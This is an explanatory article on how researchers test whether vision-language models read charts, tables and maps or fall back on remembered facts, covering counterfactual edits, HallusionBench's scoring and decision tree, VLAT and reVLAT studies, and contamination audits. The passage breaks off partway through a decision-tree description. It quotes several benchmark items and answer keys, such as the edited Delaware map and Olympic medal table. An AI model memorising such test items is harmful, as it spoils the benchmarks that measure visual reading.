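# Charts, tables and documents edited to contradict world knowledge: testing whether vision-language models read or recall

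## What an edited chart or document tests

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to read charts, maps, tables and scanned pages. The models also learn many facts in training, and these usually agree with what the image shows. For example, a chart of country populations puts China above South Korea, and a model can give that answer without using the chart. A correct answer therefore doesn't show whether the model read the chart or recalled the fact. To test this, researchers make a counterfactual edit, which changes the chart, table or page so that it contradicts a fact the model is likely to have learned, and then ask the model about it.

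A bar chart shows the heights of three mountains: Everest at 8,849 metres, K2 at 8,611 and Kangchenjunga at 8,586. Someone swaps the values for Everest and K2, so that the chart shows K2 as 238 metres taller, and asks a model which of the two is taller. "K2" is the displayed answer, which is correct according to the chart. "Everest" is the recalled answer, which is true in the world but which the chart contradicts. "Kangchenjunga" is neither, and suggests a reading failure or a guess.

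The answer "Everest" is hard to interpret. The model may have matched the bars to the wrong labels, which would be a misreading, or it may have read both heights correctly and given the familiar answer anyway, which would be an override. The distinction matters because better vision might fix the misreading without fixing the override.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy*, illustrate the problem with a bubble chart of the planets in which they swapped the sizes of Mars and Jupiter. They propose judging every answer twice, once against the chart and once against the world. On an ordinary chart, the right answer passes both checks, so it doesn't show whether the model read the chart or recalled the fact. On an edited chart, no answer about the altered fact can pass both. But as they acknowledge, an answer that fits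 the world and not the chart may come from either poor reading or a preference for stored facts. Distinguishing the two takes more evidence, such as the model's answers on the same chart with neutral labels in place of the names. If a model reliably picks the taller bar when the labels are "A" and "B", but answers "Everest" once the names return even though Everest's bar is shorter, misreading is an unlikely explanation.

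### How a vision-language model produces an answer

Many current vision-language models have three parts. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical example, a family of open models from Alibaba. An image encoder with about 400 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) turns patches of the image into lists of numbers that describe them. A connector, which is a much simpler network, compresses each two-by-two block of these lists into one vector of the size that the language model uses for pieces of text. The language model, which has 235 billion parameters in the largest version, receives these vectors together with the question and generates the answer.

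Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the same arrangement as a formula. For an image x and a question q, the probability of an answer a is

p(a | x, q) = f(a | [Z; emb(q)]), where Z = P(E(x)).

E is the encoder, P the connector and f the language model; emb(q) is the question in vector form, and the square brackets join the two sequences end to end. The formula does not require f to give Z much weight. If the question alone makes one answer very likely, as when it asks whether K2 or Everest is taller, the language model can produce that answer with almost no contribution from the image.

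A language model can answer many questions about pictures without seeing them. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues built a system with a 417-million-parameter encoder, a connector of about 50 million parameters and a 743-billion-parameter language model that had learned from text alone. They tested it with and without the images on MMMU, a benchmark of exam-style questions about pictures. It scored 71.4% with the images and 63.6% without them, while random guessing would give 26.4%. Adding the images raised accuracy from 36.7% to 56.7% in Accounting, where they hold figures that the question does not repeat, but lowered it from 63.3% to 56.7% in Art. These subject scores are rough because each subject supplies only a small share of the 805 questions. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found a similar overall pattern in *Mirage*, where four frontier models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy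 across six benchmarks when they received no images or video.

Training data may be part of the explanation. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) points out that the paired image and text data used to adapt these models is several orders of magnitude smaller than the text their language models learned from. Researchers call the resulting habit a language prior, which *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (2025) defines as memorised textual patterns that a model defaults to while under-using visual evidence. The under-used evidence may still be present inside the model. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) could often decode the correct answer about an edited picture from a model's middle layers even though its output followed the familiar expectation.

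### The method began with text

Parametric knowledge is what a model learned in training, stored in its parameters, and can state without being shown it. Contextual knowledge is whatever the user or a search system supplies with the question. ("Knowledge" is used loosely here, since the model is a network that predicts text.) Researchers created conflicts between the two in plain text before they did so with charts, and much of the vocabulary comes from that earlier work.

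Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, automated the procedure. They took a question, a passage and an answer that was a name, date or number, and replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with something else. In one example the question asks whom the United States fought in the First World War, and the altered passage has the country declaring war on Taiwan in 1917, where the original had Germany. They kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly with the original passage, asked them again with the altered one, and sorted the replies into original ("Germany"), substitute ("Taiwan") and other. From the shares of original and substitute replies, p_o and p_s, they calculated a memorization ratio:

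M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s).

Suppose a model sees 100 edited charts about mountains and gives the recalled answer 30 times, the displayed answer 50 times and something else 20 times. Its ratio is 30/80, or 0.375. The ratio leaves out the 20 other replies, so it can look good even for a model that often gives neither answer.

A model trained on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time, and it reverted to the original answer in up to 20% of cases. A model trained on questions about news articles reverted in up to 75%. Larger models relied more on memory, across versions from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. These models were small and specialised by present standards, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

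The choice of substitute is still a concern. In a passage about the gates of heaven, Longpre and colleagues replaced Saint Peter with other people and also with the United Nations. Human graders found 84% of swaps fluent when the substitute was the same kind of thing and came from the same dataset, but only 16% when it was a different kind of thing. Longpre and colleagues included the nonsensical swaps deliberately, to test common sense, but a model that ignores such a passage may be reacting to the nonsense as much as to a remembered fact. People who edit charts face the same choice, since they could change K2's height to a believable 8,849 metres or an implausible 20,000 metres.

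In *DisentQA*, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) used altered passages to train a model to give two answers to each question, one from the passage and one from memory. For a passage that said Brazil borders Poland, Romania and Belarus, the correct answers were "Brazil" from the passage and "Ukraine" from memory. The training also included passages with no relevant information, for which the correct answer from the passage was "unanswerable". The two-answer model followed altered passages 84.91% of the time, compared with 66.81% for an ordinarily trained model. A single-answer model trained on the same examples reached 84.98%, so the improvement in reading came from the examples. The second answer let users see when the passage and the model's memory disagreed.

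*Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) describes entity substitution as the most popular way to test conflicts between a document and world knowledge. *MemoReason* (2026) still uses it, replacing the familiar names in a document while keeping the document's structure, the question and the reasoning path the same.

Recall is harder to distinguish from misreading in images than in text. The model receives "Taiwan" in a passage as text, so it has relatively little room to misread it, and the answer "Germany" is fairly good evidence of recall. With a chart, the model has to recover the heights from pixels and match each one to the right label, so the answer "Everest" is much weaker evidence because it could come from a misreading. Tests on images, beginning with the edited charts, tables and maps in *HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023), therefore need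 more elaborate controls.

### Tests that resemble counterfactual edits

Several other tests also give a model unusual charts or questions, and their results are easy to confuse with those of counterfactual edits. The mountain chart can be adapted to each of these tests.

| Test | What the model receives | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edit | The values for K2 and Everest swapped; "Which is taller?" | K2 |
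| Randomised data | A random height for every mountain; "Which is taller?" | Whichever bar is taller, possibly Everest |
| Chart drawn to mislead | True heights on an axis that starts at 8,600 metres; "How much taller is Everest?" | 238 metres, or just under 3% |
| False-premise question | The original chart; "Why is K2 taller than Everest?" | That the chart does not show this |

Randomising a chart's data stops memory from helping a model answer, but does not always make the chart contradict what the model remembers. In *Do LLMs Have Visualization Literacy?*, Hong, Seto and colleagues (2025) started from a published 53-question test of how well people read charts, which they suspected GPT-4 had seen in training. They redrew the charts with random values, adjusted so that every correct answer differed from the published one, and separately asked the questions without a chart to see how the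 models would answer. This works well against memorised test answers, but for some of the redrawn charts there is no fact to recall. Lee, Kim and colleagues give the example of a scatterplot of arbitrary heights and weights, where a wrong answer does not show how a model handles a conflict between the chart and its memory. They therefore chose subjects for their own test on which a model very probably knows the relevant facts.

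A misleading chart presents true data in a distorted way. On the axis in the table, Everest's bar is more than twenty times as tall as K2's. The correct answer is the one the underlying numbers support, so recall can help. In *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations*, Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models from 2023 and 2024 on 143 questions about such charts. Average accuracy was 26.4%, about the level of random guessing (25.6%). The models did better on real-life charts (34.7%) than on two sets with invented data (24% and 22%), and Tonglet and colleagues suspect that the models answered some questions from stored knowledge of the events. If so, relying on recall can raise a model's score on misleading charts even though it lowers the score on counterfactual edits, and a single "robustness" score that pooled the two would be very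 hard to interpret.

False-premise questions put the error in the question and leave the chart unedited. In *ChartHal* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o4-mini generated questions and reference answers about charts from scientific papers, and expert annotators then checked and refined them. Of the 1,062 questions in the final set, 210 contradict the chart. GPT-5 responded properly to 16.67% of the contradictory questions and 67.78% of the normal ones; for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 49.52% and 58.58%. A model fails the contradictory questions by going along with the user's wording, which need not involve any remembered fact. The K2 version in the table is a poor example of this kind of question because a model could reject its premise from memory without reading the chart. Models mostly can't do that with charts from research papers.

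### Why charts and documents differ from photographs

Researchers run similar tests on pictures of objects. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, used an image of an ostrich with a third leg added. A model that answers that the ostrich has two legs is wrong about this picture, but the same answer would be right for nearly any other picture of an ostrich. Prior knowledge is a much less reliable guide to the contents of a chart.

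One reason is that these images must be read precisely. The heights of K2 and Everest differ by less than 3%, so a model could describe the general look of the chart correctly and still get the order wrong. Tables and printed documents are easier to read because they give their values in digits, but changing one digit can change the answer.

The other reason is that scientists, governments and journalists often publish charts and documents to report something the reader does not yet know, as with the daily charts of the COVID-19 pandemic that Tonglet and colleagues mention. A model that fills in the expected value is least useful when the reported value is surprising, whether the reader is a person or a software agent acting on a dashboard.

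In March 1987 the *New York Times* and other outlets reported that K2 was 8,859 metres high, eleven metres higher than Everest, as Ardito Desio recounts in *Which Is the Highest Mountain in the World?* The figure came from satellite measurements by the astronomer George Wallerstein. When the *American Alpine Journal* printed Wallerstein's article, *The Possible Altitude of K2* (1987), its editor warned that the observations had been "extremely brief and cursory". Later that year an Italian expedition under Desio refuted the claim, and *Time* reported its finding that Everest was higher by 840 feet (about 256 metres). A newspaper chart from that March would have looked much like the edited one. A model that read it and answered "Everest" would have misstated what the newspaper reported, even though Everest is higher.

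## HallusionBench: one question asked with no image, the true image and an edited image

HallusionBench has 1,129 yes/no questions about 346 images. Guan and colleagues collected 165 of the images and edited them by hand to make the other 181. The name combines "hallucination" and "illusion", the two kinds of failure they wanted to tell apart. Developers still quote scores on the benchmark when they release a model, so it matters how much of it concerns edited charts and documents, and whether its method of sorting failures works.

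### What the questions cover

A "visual dependent" question can't be answered without the picture, such as whether the orange circle on the right is the same size as the one on the left. A model could answer a "visual supplement" question from memory, such as whether New Mexico is larger than Texas. HallusionBench asks its questions in up to three conditions: with no image, with the original image and with an edited one. The no-image condition shows how the model answers from memory. The edited map swaps New Mexico and Texas, so the correct answer for that image is "yes".

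The edits include flipping an image, reversing a sequence, masking part of a picture, and changing printed characters, objects or colours. Among the charts and documents, one edit lowers China's gold medal count at the 2008 Olympics from 51 to 23, another relabels the Atlantic Ocean as the Pacific, and a third changes the start of a printed value of pi from 3.1415 to 3.1615.

Charts, tables, maps and images of text account for 538 of the 1,129 questions, and only 190 of those use an edited image.

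| Subject | No image | Original image | Edited image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 76 | 68 | 62 | 206 |
| Tables | 43 | 43 | 69 | 155 |
| Maps | 32 | 32 | 32 | 96 |
| Images of text | 27 | 27 | 27 | 81 |
| All visual supplement | 178 | 170 | 190 | 538 |
| Illusions, geometry, video frames, posters, other | none | 277 | 314 | 591 |
| Whole benchmark | 178 | 447 | 504 | 1,129 |

The 190 questions are 17% of the benchmark, and some of them contradict nothing a model has learned. One chart shows which country imported the most gold, silverware and jewellery in 2018, and another shows British exports of bread and biscuits from 2001 to 2019. GPT-4V (OpenAI's version of GPT-4 that accepts images) replied that it did not have the figures when asked about these without the chart. A wrong answer about such a chart can't be an override, because there was no fact to recall. Some other edits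 only rotate a chart without changing its values. The overall score on HallusionBench therefore depends mostly on other things, such as comparing the lengths of lines or telling whether a car in a series of frames is parking or leaving.

### Three ways to count correct answers

The models replied in their own words, and GPT-4 graded each reply as correct, incorrect or unclear by comparing it with the reference answer. Guan and colleagues averaged three rounds of this grading. People also graded the replies of two models, with similar results. An uncertain reply counts as wrong when the question comes with an image but as correct when it doesn't, because the benchmark is not a test of general knowledge.

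Write b(I, q) = 1 if the model answers question q correctly for image I, and 0 otherwise. The benchmark has three accuracy scores:

- All-question accuracy (aAcc) is the average of b over every combination of image and question.
- Figure accuracy (fAcc) is the share of images for which b = 1 on every question about the image.
- Question-pair accuracy (qAcc) is the share of questions for which b = 1 in every version, edited and unedited.

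The mountain chart shows how much these can differ. Suppose a model always answers from memory, and the edited chart swaps the heights of Everest and K2.

| Question | No image | Original chart | Edited chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Everest taller than K2? | "Yes", correct | "Yes", correct | "Yes", wrong |
| Is K2 the tallest of the three? | "No", correct | "No", correct | "No", wrong |
| Is Kangchenjunga the shortest? | "Yes", correct | "Yes", correct | "Yes", correct |

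A model that ignores the images scores 7/9, or 78%, on all-question accuracy. Its figure accuracy is 1/2, because it answers every question about the original chart correctly but not every question about the edited one. Its question-pair accuracy, the strictest score, is 1/3, because the edit doesn't change Kangchenjunga's position and the model still gets that question right.

Random guessing also does much worse on the stricter scores. It gets a single yes-or-no question right half the time, but it gets both of two versions right only a quarter of the time, and all three of three versions an eighth of the time.

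### Results from 2023 and early 2024

Guan and colleagues tested 15 models, all now obsolete. GPT-4V did best, with a question-pair accuracy of 31.42% when people graded its replies and 28.79% when GPT-4 did. Anthropic's Claude 3 reached 21.76%. The other 13 scored below 15.60%, the paper's figure for random answers. Some models were strongly biased toward answering "yes". The open model LLaVA-1.5 had a share of "yes" answers 27 percentage points higher than the answer key, and 76% of its wrong answers were "yes".

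On edited images, GPT-4V answered 38.37% of questions correctly, compared with 79.56% of the "easy" questions, which have no edited image. The paper's random baseline for edited images is 39.06%, which would make GPT-4V about as good as guessing, but 50% is a better comparison because random yes/no answers should be right about half the time whatever the answer key contains. The published percentages fit a set of 430 questions (rather than the 504 in the paper's own table of contents), and 39% is about four and a half standard deviations below the expected result for 430 coin tosses.

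GPT-4V scored clearly below the 50% expected from guessing, as it would if it often gave the answer that was right for the unedited image. The score does not show whether the model missed the edits or noticed and ignored them, since both lead to the same answer. Uncertain replies also lower the score, because they count as wrong.

A higher score on edited images did not indicate better reading either. InstructBLIP, an older open model, scored highest at 45.12%, but it got only 35.60% of the easy questions right and tended to answer "no".

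Guan and colleagues also sorted the failures by cause. For GPT-4V, they attributed 21.86% to "language hallucination", in which the model relied on its parametric knowledge or on false assumptions, and 46.17% to "visual illusion", in which it misread the image. The remaining 31.97% were mixed or uncertain. How well these percentages separate override from misreading depends on the rules used to sort the failures.

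### How the decision tree assigns a cause

The sorting uses control pairs, in which a model answers the same question under two conditions. In one pair, the question is whether Delaware is the farthest north of Arizona, Oklahoma, North Carolina and Delaware. Without an image, GPT-4V correctly answered "yes". Guan and colleagues then showed it a map with Delaware and Arizona swapped and repeated the question, adding "on the map". The correct answer for this map is "no", because Arizona is now farthest north, but GPT-4V answered "yes" again.

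The decision tree handles the case as follows:

1. This is a visual supplement question, so the comparison starts with the reply given without an image.
2. That reply was correct.
3. The reply about the map was wrong.
4. The map was an edited one.
5. The two replies were the same, so the failure counts as language hallucination.

If the replies had differed at step 5, the tree would have classified the failure as a visual illusion. It also uses that label when the model gets an unedited image wrong or gives an uncertain reply about an image. But if the model was already wrong without an image, a second wrong reply counts as language hallucination if it matches the first and as mixed if it differs. For visual dependent questions, the original image replaces the no-image condition, and an error on the original always counts as a visual illusion.

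Guan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4V had learned where Delaware is and could not answer according to the edited map. They may be right, but a model that failed to find Delaware on the map, or matched the labels to the wrong outlines, could also have answered "yes".

### Why a yes/no answer cannot separate the two causes

HallusionBench uses yes/no questions to "keep evaluation simple", according to its dataset page on Hugging Face. As a result, step 5 no longer provides any information.

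Suppose a question has only two definite answers, and editing the image changes which one is correct. Without an image, the model gives the answer that is true in the world. If it then gives a definite but wrong answer about the edited image, that answer must be the same one, because it is the only other option. The two replies therefore match whether the model overrode what it read, misread the labels or guessed at random.

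The same reasoning covers the other combinations. For a visual supplement question with an edited image and two definite answers, the label follows from facts that are settled before anyone compares the replies:

| Answer without an image | Does the edit flip the right answer? | A wrong answer about the edited image must be | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | The same | Language hallucination |
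| Correct | No | Different | Visual illusion |
| Wrong | Yes | Different | Mixed |
| Wrong | No | The same | Language hallucination |

When a model knows the facts, the edit therefore determines how its errors are classified. Any error counts as a language hallucination if the edit flips the correct answer, and as a visual illusion if it doesn't.

A little arithmetic shows how much this can hide. Suppose that a model knows all the relevant facts and can read a share r of the edited charts. Among those it gives the recalled answer anyway to a share o, which is the rate of override. It guesses on the charts that it can't read. If every edit flips the answer, the share of wrong answers is

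ro + (1 − r)/2.

A model that reads every chart and overrides a fifth of them gets 20% wrong (r = 1, o = 0.2). A model that reads only 60% of the charts and never overrides any also gets 20% wrong (r = 0.6, o = 0). The decision tree attributes all these errors to language hallucination, although the second model's only problem is its vision. Later tests reduce this ambiguity by offering several wrong options, only one of which is the recalled answer.

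### What the written replies reveal

Guan and colleagues partly avoided the problem because the models explained their answers. For example, one question is whether China won the most gold medals at the 2008 Olympics, followed by the United States and Russia. Without an image, GPT-4V said "yes" and gave totals of 51 for China and 36 for the United States. The edited medal table gives China 23 gold medals, the United States 36 and Russia 23. From this table, GPT-4V reported 36 for China, 19 for the United States and 23 for Russia, and concluded that China led with Russia second.

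This is a misreading, since the 36 in the table belongs to the United States and the 19 to Great Britain. GPT-4V's new totals for China and the United States also differ from those it gave from memory. The tree labels the case a visual illusion only because the written reply put the countries in a different order from the earlier one. If GPT-4V had been forced to answer in one word, the tree would have counted "yes" as language hallucination, while "no" would have been correct.

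Scoring only the yes or no can also mark a misreading as correct. Guan and colleagues edited a picture of two lines to shorten the vertical one, then asked whether the lines were the same length. GPT-4V said no, because the vertical line was longer. The "no" matches the answer key, so the error is visible only in the explanation.

But a model's explanation does not always show whether it read the image or relied on memory. Shown the altered value of pi, GPT-4V said that the number in the image began with 3.1415926. It may have filled in the digits it knew, but the edit is so close to the familiar value that misreading a single 6 as a 4 would produce the same answer.

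The "visual illusion" category has problems of its own, because it takes in uncertain replies of every kind:

- GPT-4V declined to say whether a lengthened vertical line was longer than a horizontal one. It explained that such pictures often show a well-known illusion in which the lines are equal. Memory of the illusion seems to have played a part, but the tree can only call this a visual failure, as the paper acknowledges.
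- An image shows part of Churchill's "We shall fight on the beaches" speech, and the question is whether "the text in this figure" was made in the United Kingdom. GPT-4V identified the speech and where Churchill gave it, but added that someone could have produced the image anywhere. That objection to the wording counts as a visual illusion.

By the same rule, a model that said the chart conflicted with real-world facts but didn't choose between them would probably get the visual label too, even if it had read the chart perfectly.

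The label "language hallucination" also does not always mean that the model relied on memory instead of the image. Without an image, LLaVA-1.5 wrongly said that both New York and Michigan border Lake Huron. Given an unedited map, it correctly answered that New York was not the only state on the lake. The decision tree still records this pair as language hallucination because the answer without an image was wrong.

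Another case suggests that the two causes can act together. GPT-4V read a bar chart of countries by land area correctly and said that China was fourth. After Guan and colleagues rotated the chart, it said that China was third. They attribute the change to visual illusion, and the rotation evidently made the chart harder to read. But "third" is also the familiar answer, so GPT-4V may have recalled it when it could not read the chart, an error that a single label cannot describe.

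The 21.86% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often GPT-4V overrode what it had read. False beliefs inflate it, as do misreadings when an edit flips the answer, while some influence of memory is classified as visual illusion instead. The figure also covers failures across the whole benchmark, including optical illusions and reversed video frames. The individual replies in the paper are better evidence than the percentages.

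### Doubtful and outdated answers

One question is whether China has the largest population in the world, followed by India and then the United States. With no image, the answer key gives "yes". The edited chart puts the United Kingdom first, ahead of China and the United States, so the correct answer according to the chart is "no". India overtook China in 2023, so a model relying on up-to-date population data would answer "no" from memory. It would be marked right on the edited chart without reading it, and wrong on the version with no image because the answer key uses the old ranking.

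The wording of the population question is also a problem. It is the same with and without the chart and asks about "the world", so answering from world knowledge instead of the chart is not obviously a mistake. The Delaware question includes the words "on the map", which make clear that the answer should come from the map.

A question about land area has a different fault. Its answer key ranks China third, but GPT-4V answered "no" without an image, explaining that China is third by total area and second by land area alone. Guan and colleagues praise this reply as correct and rigorous, although it contradicts their key. On a chart edited to swap China with the United States, China is fourth, so the right answer is also "no". A bare "no" would not show whether the model had used the chart, but GPT-4V's full reply did, because it listed Russia, Canada and the United States as the top three.

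### Scores since 2025

Developers mostly report HallusionBench as one number. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* compares four large models, each with and without extended reasoning before the answer:

| Model | With extended reasoning | With little or none |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.7 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5 | 65.7 | 53.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.7 | 60.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 60.4 | 55.1 |

In 2026 Qwen, Alibaba's model team, listed HallusionBench scores of 71.4 for its Qwen3.5, 69.8 for Kimi K2.5, 68.6 for Gemini 3 Pro, 65.2 for GPT-5.2 and 64.1 for Claude 4.5 Opus. Neither list shows which of the three accuracy measures was used or includes separate results for charts, tables or maps.

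Whether Qwen3-VL's score of 66.7 is an improvement on GPT-4V depends on which metric was used. In 2023, GPT-4V had an all-question accuracy of 67.58% and a question-pair accuracy of 31.42%. Qwen3-VL's score is slightly lower than GPT-4V's if it is an all-question accuracy, but more than twice as high if it is a question-pair accuracy.

Sites that collect published results list inconsistent scores for HallusionBench. Wizwand's *Hallucination Control on HallusionBench* lists the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL at 57.1 in January 2026, under the heading "General Score". Wizwand's *Hallucination Evaluation on Hallusion* lists the same model at 71.4 in April. The same two pages list the older Qwen2.5-VL at 47.8 for its 72-billion-parameter version and 69.5 for its 7-billion-parameter version. A small model is unlikely to beat a much larger version by 22 points, so the pages are probably reporting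 different metrics or ways of running the test. LLM Stats' *Hallusion Bench* ranks Qwen3.5-27B first at 70.0%, but covers only 16 models.

EvalScope, an open toolkit for running benchmarks, uses only the 951 of Guan and colleagues' questions that come with an image, and tells the model to answer "YES or NO without an explanation". This removes the 178 questions without an image, which showed how the model answered before seeing one. It also removes the written explanations, which were the only way to recognise the misread medal table. With these changes, the decision tree can't be applied to charts. Dropping the 178 questions also lowers the all-question accuracy of the imaginary model that ignores the mountain chart, from 78% to 67%.

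EvalScope calculates all three accuracies and breaks them down by subject, so the detail is missing mostly because developers don't publish it. Outsiders could fill some of the gap, because Stanford's AIMS lab, which marks the benchmark as not yet saturated, has released the individual results of 253 models on the 951 questions from Guan and colleagues. Separate scores for the 190 edited charts, tables, maps and texts would be a much better guide to how models handle counterfactual edits than the headline numbers, although they still wouldn't distinguish misreading an image from letting prior knowledge override it.

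### Contamination and audits

The questions have been public since 27 October 2023, when, according to Hugging Face, the first release made 254 questions about 69 figures available for download, with annotations and images. A model whose training data included the answers could do well on the edited charts without reading them. In *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025) place HallusionBench among the fixed public benchmarks that researchers check for contamination only after the fact, for instance by searching training text for overlapping phrases. Such a search can miss an edited image, and it requires training data that developers rarely share.

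In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) ran three fairly small models on the 951 questions with and without the images. The models' average accuracy was exactly the same both times on about 24% of the questions. Some ties occur by chance, so they shuffled the no-image results among the questions 999 times, which gave an average of 18.5%. The excess of 5.4 percentage points suggests that the images made no difference on more questions than chance would explain. The excess was larger for visual supplement questions (7.6 points) than for visual dependent ones (3.4 points).

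That difference is plausible, since models can answer many questions about unedited charts and maps from memory. A tie can also mean that all three models were wrong both times, so the excess doesn't measure recall alone.

Degtiarev and colleagues then tested whether ranking the questions by how much the image helped would separate the two types. The ranking did no better than chance (0.49, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation). The edited charts may be part of the reason. When an edit flips the correct answer, a model that answers from memory gets the question wrong without the image. Reading the chart then brings a large gain, because the model needs the image to answer correctly even though it is classed as "supplementary".

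They concluded that their audit method had not been shown to work on yes/no benchmarks. The method checks for faulty answer keys by flagging questions on which all the models choose the same option and the key marks it wrong. This check looks for option letters, so it could not be applied to HallusionBench. Nobody in the study reviewed the 951 answers by hand either, so an outdated item such as the population question would have gone unnoticed.

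## Why correct answers about ordinary charts do not prove that a model reads them

A model has two ways to get the right answer about an ordinary chart, because the chart and the world agree. Suppose that it can read a share r of the charts in a test, that it already knows a share k of the answers, and that it goes wrong only when both reading and memory fail. If the two are unrelated, its accuracy is

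1 − (1 − r)(1 − k) = r + k − rk.

Suppose a model answers correctly if it either reads the chart or already knows the answer, and that the two are independent. A model that reads 90% of the charts and knows 30% of the answers then scores 93%, as does one that reads 30% and knows 90%. Only the first would be much use on a chart of new data, because neither would already know the answers.

Researchers have two standard checks. The question-only test removes the chart, so the model's accuracy estimates k, plus some lucky guesses. This shows that the model could have answered from memory, but not that it did so when the chart was there. The other check randomises the chart's data. If this makes every remembered answer wrong, accuracy (ignoring guesses) is r(1 − o), where o is again the rate of override on the charts that the model can read. As with the edited images in HallusionBench, the score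 alone can't show whether errors came from override or misreading.

### VLAT and reVLAT

Much of this research uses the Visualization Literacy Assessment Test (VLAT), published in 2017 to measure how well non-experts read charts. It has 53 multiple-choice questions on 12 types of chart, including bar charts, maps and treemaps (which divide a rectangle into areas proportional to the values). The tasks include reading a value, finding the highest or lowest item and comparing two items. People score 65.5% on average.

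Many of the charts show real data, such as oil prices in 2015 or unemployment in US states. Most people won't remember the price of oil in February 2015 and have to read it from the chart, but a model may have learned it. Li and Liu (2024), in *Visualization Literacy of Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro on VLAT and a shorter version. They called the models' performance competitive and found that the models beat people at identifying correlations, clusters and hierarchies. Tests with unaltered charts can't rule out that memory contributed to those scores.

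Hong and colleagues' randomised version of the test, which later papers call reVLAT, keeps the chart types and tasks but replaces the values. It also leaves out printed values, because in a pilot the models copied printed numbers even when the bars didn't match them. reVLAT therefore tests whether a model can judge lengths, positions and colours, which is harder than reading numbers printed on a chart.

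### Two studies of GPT-4V that disagreed

Early in 2024, two groups tested GPT-4V on charts and reached opposite conclusions about whether it relied on prior knowledge. Bendeck and Stasko (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the GPT-4 Multimodal Language Model on Visualization Literacy*, gave it the original VLAT. It answered 28 questions correctly, skipped 9 and got 16 wrong. After a penalty for guessing, its score was at about the 16th percentile of people. They then made 12 new charts with artificial data and wrote 53 new questions of the same types. GPT-4V did about as well as before and did poorly on the same kinds of question, so they found "little evidence" that prior knowledge had helped it. Hong and colleagues, however, concluded that GPT-4V and Gemini relied heavily on prior knowledge.

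| | Bendeck and Stasko | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per question | 3, all of which had to be correct | 120, with the options in varying order |
| If the model was unsure | It could skip the question | It had to guess |
| Told to use only the chart | Yes | No |
| New data | Artificial | Random, with every answer different from VLAT's |
| Same questions without a chart | No | Yes |
| Same charts without names | No | Yes |

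The two groups were partly measuring different things. Bendeck and Stasko tested whether memory had raised GPT-4V's score on the original charts, and its similar scores on new charts suggest that memory had not helped much. Hong and colleagues made sure that the published answers were wrong for their charts, which is a better way to test whether memory can lower a score.

Some of the evidence from Hong and colleagues is weaker than it looks. They divided the questions into 49 combinations of chart type and task. Seeing the chart significantly improved GPT-4's accuracy in 18 of them and Gemini's in 20. They took this as a sign that the models mostly used what they already knew, but a chart would also fail to help a model that can't read it. They also used text versions of GPT-4 and Gemini for the questions without charts, so the chart was not the only difference between the two conditions.

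A score below the level of guessing suggests that a model is recalling an answer, but does not prove it. GPT-4 never identified the Asian country with the fastest internet in 120 attempts, although guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. A remembered answer would explain that. However, both models also scored zero when asked about the most unusual point in a scatterplot of 85 men's heights and weights, a question with no real-world fact to remember. A model can also score zero by misreading a chart in the same way every time.

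The answer format also affected accuracy. GPT-4 chose the correct option 6% of the time when asked which rating passengers most often gave a taxi, but when the question had no options, it gave a number in the correct range in all 120 attempts.

Better evidence comes from replacing the names on the charts with labels such as "Country N" and "Party A". On the 40 questions where this was possible, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 30.90%, about the level of guessing, to 41.96%. Gemini's rose less, from 38.98% to 43.13%. GPT-4 gained most on a chart of political approval ratings, where hiding the parties' names raised its accuracy from 4.17% to 36.81%. The bars were the same, so poor vision alone doesn't explain the lower score with names. But GPT-4 still got about 58% of the 40 questions wrong without the names, so misreading was probably the larger problem.

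### How often a model can answer without the chart

A year after reporting favourable results, Li and Liu and their co-authors questioned such scores in *See or Recall* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025). They gave GPT-4o the questions from three benchmarks with and without the charts. The benchmarks included VILA, a larger test modelled on VLAT with questions written by a language model, and ChartQA, which asks for short answers instead of offering options.

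| Benchmark | Questions | Correct with the chart | Correct only with the chart | Correct both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLAT | 53 | 67.9% | 35.8% | 32.1% |
| VILA | 1,103 | 67.8% | 21.2% | 46.6% |
| ChartQA | 1,250 | 84.5% | 68.5% | 16.0% |

Of the VLAT questions that GPT-4o answered correctly with the chart, it could also answer nearly half without it. The result for VILA is more surprising because its charts show random data, which a model can't have learned as facts. But many VILA questions ask what a chart is about, and their wording often reveals the answer. A correct answer without a chart can therefore come from clues in the question or from memory.

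A model can also infer the answer from the options. One VLAT question asks for the range of oil prices in 2015 and offers $35–$65, $48.36–$60.95, $37.04–$48.36 and $37.04–$60.95. Li and colleagues removed the chart and every mention of oil, dollars and the year, and GPT-4o still chose the correct last option 90% of the time. Its output included the explanation that this range combined two of the others. With the chart and the original wording, it was right only 67% of the time.

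To sort questions by these influences, Li and colleagues used a rule-based decision tree:

1. GPT-4o receives the question with no chart and with names, dates and similar context removed. If it answers correctly, the question fails the check, because something other than reading or factual memory gives the answer away.
2. GPT-4o receives the original question, still with no chart. If it answers correctly, the question fails because memory is enough.
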